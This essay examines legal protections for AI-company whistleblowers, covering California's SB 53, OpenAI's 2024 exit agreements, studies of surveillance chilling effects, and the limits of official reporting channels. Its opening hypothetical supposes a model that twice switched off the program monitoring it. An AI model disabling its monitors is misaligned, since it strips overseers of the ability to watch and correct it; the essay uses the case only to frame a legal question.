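Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large AI company in San Francisco finds that a model has twice switched off the program monitoring it. The company said in its published framework that it won't release a model that does this, but managers plan to release this one next week. The engineer writes a four-page report.

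**The engineer sends it to California's attorney general.** This disclosure has about the strongest protection available. The engineer is almost certainly a covered employee, and doesn't need to prove a catastrophic risk because ignoring the framework would break SB 53. The trade-secret immunity should also apply if the engineer sent the report in confidence. If the company fires the engineer, the engineer need only show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A judge can also grant relief before the case ends, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other staff when deciding whether to do so.

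The company might still find out who wrote the report. SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests, but the attorney general may have to ask the company for an explanation. Someone on the security team could paste that request into a search tool as easily as a news article. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid the search, but it restricts what the company can do to the engineer afterwards.

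**The engineer sends the same four pages to a reporter.** None of the American laws in the table protects this disclosure. The company could fire the engineer and perhaps sue over the confidentiality agreement, even if every word was true and the article stopped a dangerous release. In the EU, the engineer could seek protection by arguing that the danger was imminent.

The harder case is an engineer who writes to the attorney general on Monday and to a reporter on Friday. The company would say it fired the engineer for contacting the reporter. That argument would be strong if the company had always fired people who gave documents to the press. It would be much weaker if the company's investigation began on Tuesday, before the engineer had contacted the reporter.

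If an employee sends a reporter a plan for a cheaper subscription, no whistleblower law protects the employee. Sending the plan to the attorney general instead wouldn't change that, because it reveals neither a danger nor a crime. The company can investigate and dismiss the employee, subject to the rules on searching messages and using automated systems.

The tool would do the same thing in the second and third cases, and American law would mostly let the company treat the two leaks alike. An investigator who reads the article will see that one leak is a warning and the other is a product announcement, but won't learn whether the engineer had also gone to the attorney general.

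### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI's staff have particular reasons to be wary of promises about speaking freely. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity (a stake in the company's value) they had already earned as part of their pay. William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, later told a Senate hearing that "you would lose all the equity you had in the company", the San Francisco Public Press reported.

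Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million.

Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. On 22 May, Vox reported on leaked company documents, including some that Altman had signed, which gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. A day later, OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

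The practice ended within a week of the first article. Whoever gave Vox the documents presumably broke OpenAI's rules, and the company then agreed that the clause should never have been there. The leak was unusually easy to defend because it contained no research and helped no competitor. Labour law might have protected a non-manager who shared the terms, since they concerned pay. The case shows that a leak can lead a company to fix something its own managers had failed to fix, but it is weak evidence about leaks of technical secrets.

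On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to give staff a way to contact the board, regulators and an independent expert body anonymously, and to support open criticism by staff.

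Their last request went further than any of the American laws. They wanted companies not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. The request resembles the EU's approach, and it would have protected the engineer in the second invented case only if the company and the authorities had first had a chance to act.

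The SEC letter followed on 1 July. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, it alleged that OpenAI's agreements made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards, and asked the commission to fine the company for each improper agreement. The Washington Post, which broke the story, also reported an allegation that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If true, that was more serious than the ban on criticism, because it would have blocked the route that employers say staff should use.

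Senators then asked OpenAI to promise not to enforce its nondisparagement agreements and to remove other terms that could penalise people who raised concerns, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported. According to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), OpenAI said it had already changed its departure process and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies. The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

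In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Employees can speak to managers or to the legal and personnel departments, or use a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The policy bans retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to the authorities. It doesn't permit them to take confidential information to the press.

### Does monitoring deter lawful reports?

A leak-tracing tool is supposed to deter leaks, but it has a *chilling effect* if people also hold back from lawful speech because they fear being watched or punished. An employee who wants to report a danger will often start by asking a colleague on Slack whether they have noticed it too. The employee may not send that message if they think the security team might later find it.

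No published study seems to have measured how a tool like this affects safety reports. Most of the relevant research concerns governments.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects between January 2012 and August 2014. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on how Penney measured the change. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so this is fairly good evidence that people avoid innocent behaviour when they think someone may be watching, although view counts can't show what any individual reader was thinking.

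In an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), 255 people read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes. Some first saw a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. In that group, people who considered surveillance justified were less willing to give an opinion when they thought most others disagreed with them. A worried engineer on an enthusiastic product team is in a similar position, although the participants risked only an argument on Facebook.

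A 2014 report by Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union dealt more directly with leaks. Many of the 46 journalists interviewed for it said that officials had become more reluctant to talk, even about matters that weren't secret. But the journalists were describing other people's motives, had an obvious stake in the subject, and gave no before-and-after count of their conversations with officials.

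Workplace research is mostly about productivity. Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 workers and found that electronic monitoring was associated with more stress but no clear improvement in performance. They didn't study whistleblowing.

These studies make some chilling effect at OpenAI likely, but we can't infer its size from them. An employee has less to fear than a suspected terrorist and a lot more than someone commenting on Facebook, because their employer knows who they are and they could lose their job and equity over a mistake. However, many OpenAI employees must have assumed long before The Information's report that the company could read its own Slack. For them, the tool would change only how likely a search was.

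OpenAI is better placed than any academic to check whether news of the tool discouraged employees from reporting problems. It could compare how many reports its hotline received, and how many of the people reporting gave their names, before and after the story appeared. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that people were afraid or that there was less to report.

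### Why employers want warnings kept confidential

OpenAI can argue that a worried employee doesn't need a journalist. The attorney general can demand an explanation from the company, and the employee's report stays out of public records. A newspaper article about a weakness in a model's monitoring also reaches competitors and hostile governments. The reporter may misunderstand the weakness, and the company can't correct the article without revealing more.

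Leaks can also discourage employees from putting concerns in writing. An engineer who expects to see an internal argument in the newspaper may say "I think this launch is a mistake" over coffee instead of writing it down. That leaves no written warning for the company or for anyone who later investigates what went wrong.

This argument influenced SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the law, told the San Francisco Public Press that covering too many people would mean more of them might use the protections unfairly. He said the aim was to protect the public while respecting the companies' concern for their trade secrets. That aim is reasonable, and an absolute right to publish internal documents would help anyone stealing research. But the argument holds only if the confidential channels work.

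### Do the official channels work?

Some OpenAI employees have already tried raising safety concerns internally. Two warned executives before the Hugging Face attack, but the executives continued testing. Aschenbrenner says he was reprimanded for his memo to the board. Both accounts come from people who felt ignored, and complaints that managers quietly fix don't become public. These cases may therefore not be typical, but the warning before the Hugging Face attack was the most important one to heed.

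Reporting to the state also has weaknesses. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal agency has taken responsibility for catastrophic AI risks. The institute is also unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but the employee would have to bring it just after losing their job.

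SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting safety problems, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. According to the Institute for Law & AI, companies could probably work out who wrote many of these reports, particularly if only safety staff can use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. A report about how one model is monitored might have only a dozen plausible authors, even before anyone checks an access list. OpenAI could reduce this worry considerably by promising never to use the custom ChatGPT on safety reports. It hasn't said publicly whether it has such a rule.

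Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October 2026, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They called Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed that month, "apparent whistleblowers". OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. The legislators seem not to have considered that the promise they requested might not protect employees who deny being the source of a leak.

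California's laws wouldn't ordinarily protect an employee who took a concern to Redwood or METR, because a private safety organisation is neither a government agency nor the employee's superior. Yet those organisations may understand the problem much better than the attorney general's staff. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke "too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

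Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, argue that companies under voluntary rules will share what suits them and hide the rest. They note that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Their work gives them a strong interest in this conclusion, and they can't know what the three researchers sent or to whom. But the gap in the law exists whether or not they are right about OpenAI.

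Retaliation is also very difficult to prove. Economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had been fired, pushed out or given different duties. Those cases date from 1996 to 2004 and concern fraud, so the figure may not apply to AI companies today. Still, it suggests why a ban on retaliation may not reassure an engineer who depends on their salary.

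From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymised annual report on the warnings received from covered employees, which should provide some evidence on whether the state's channels work.
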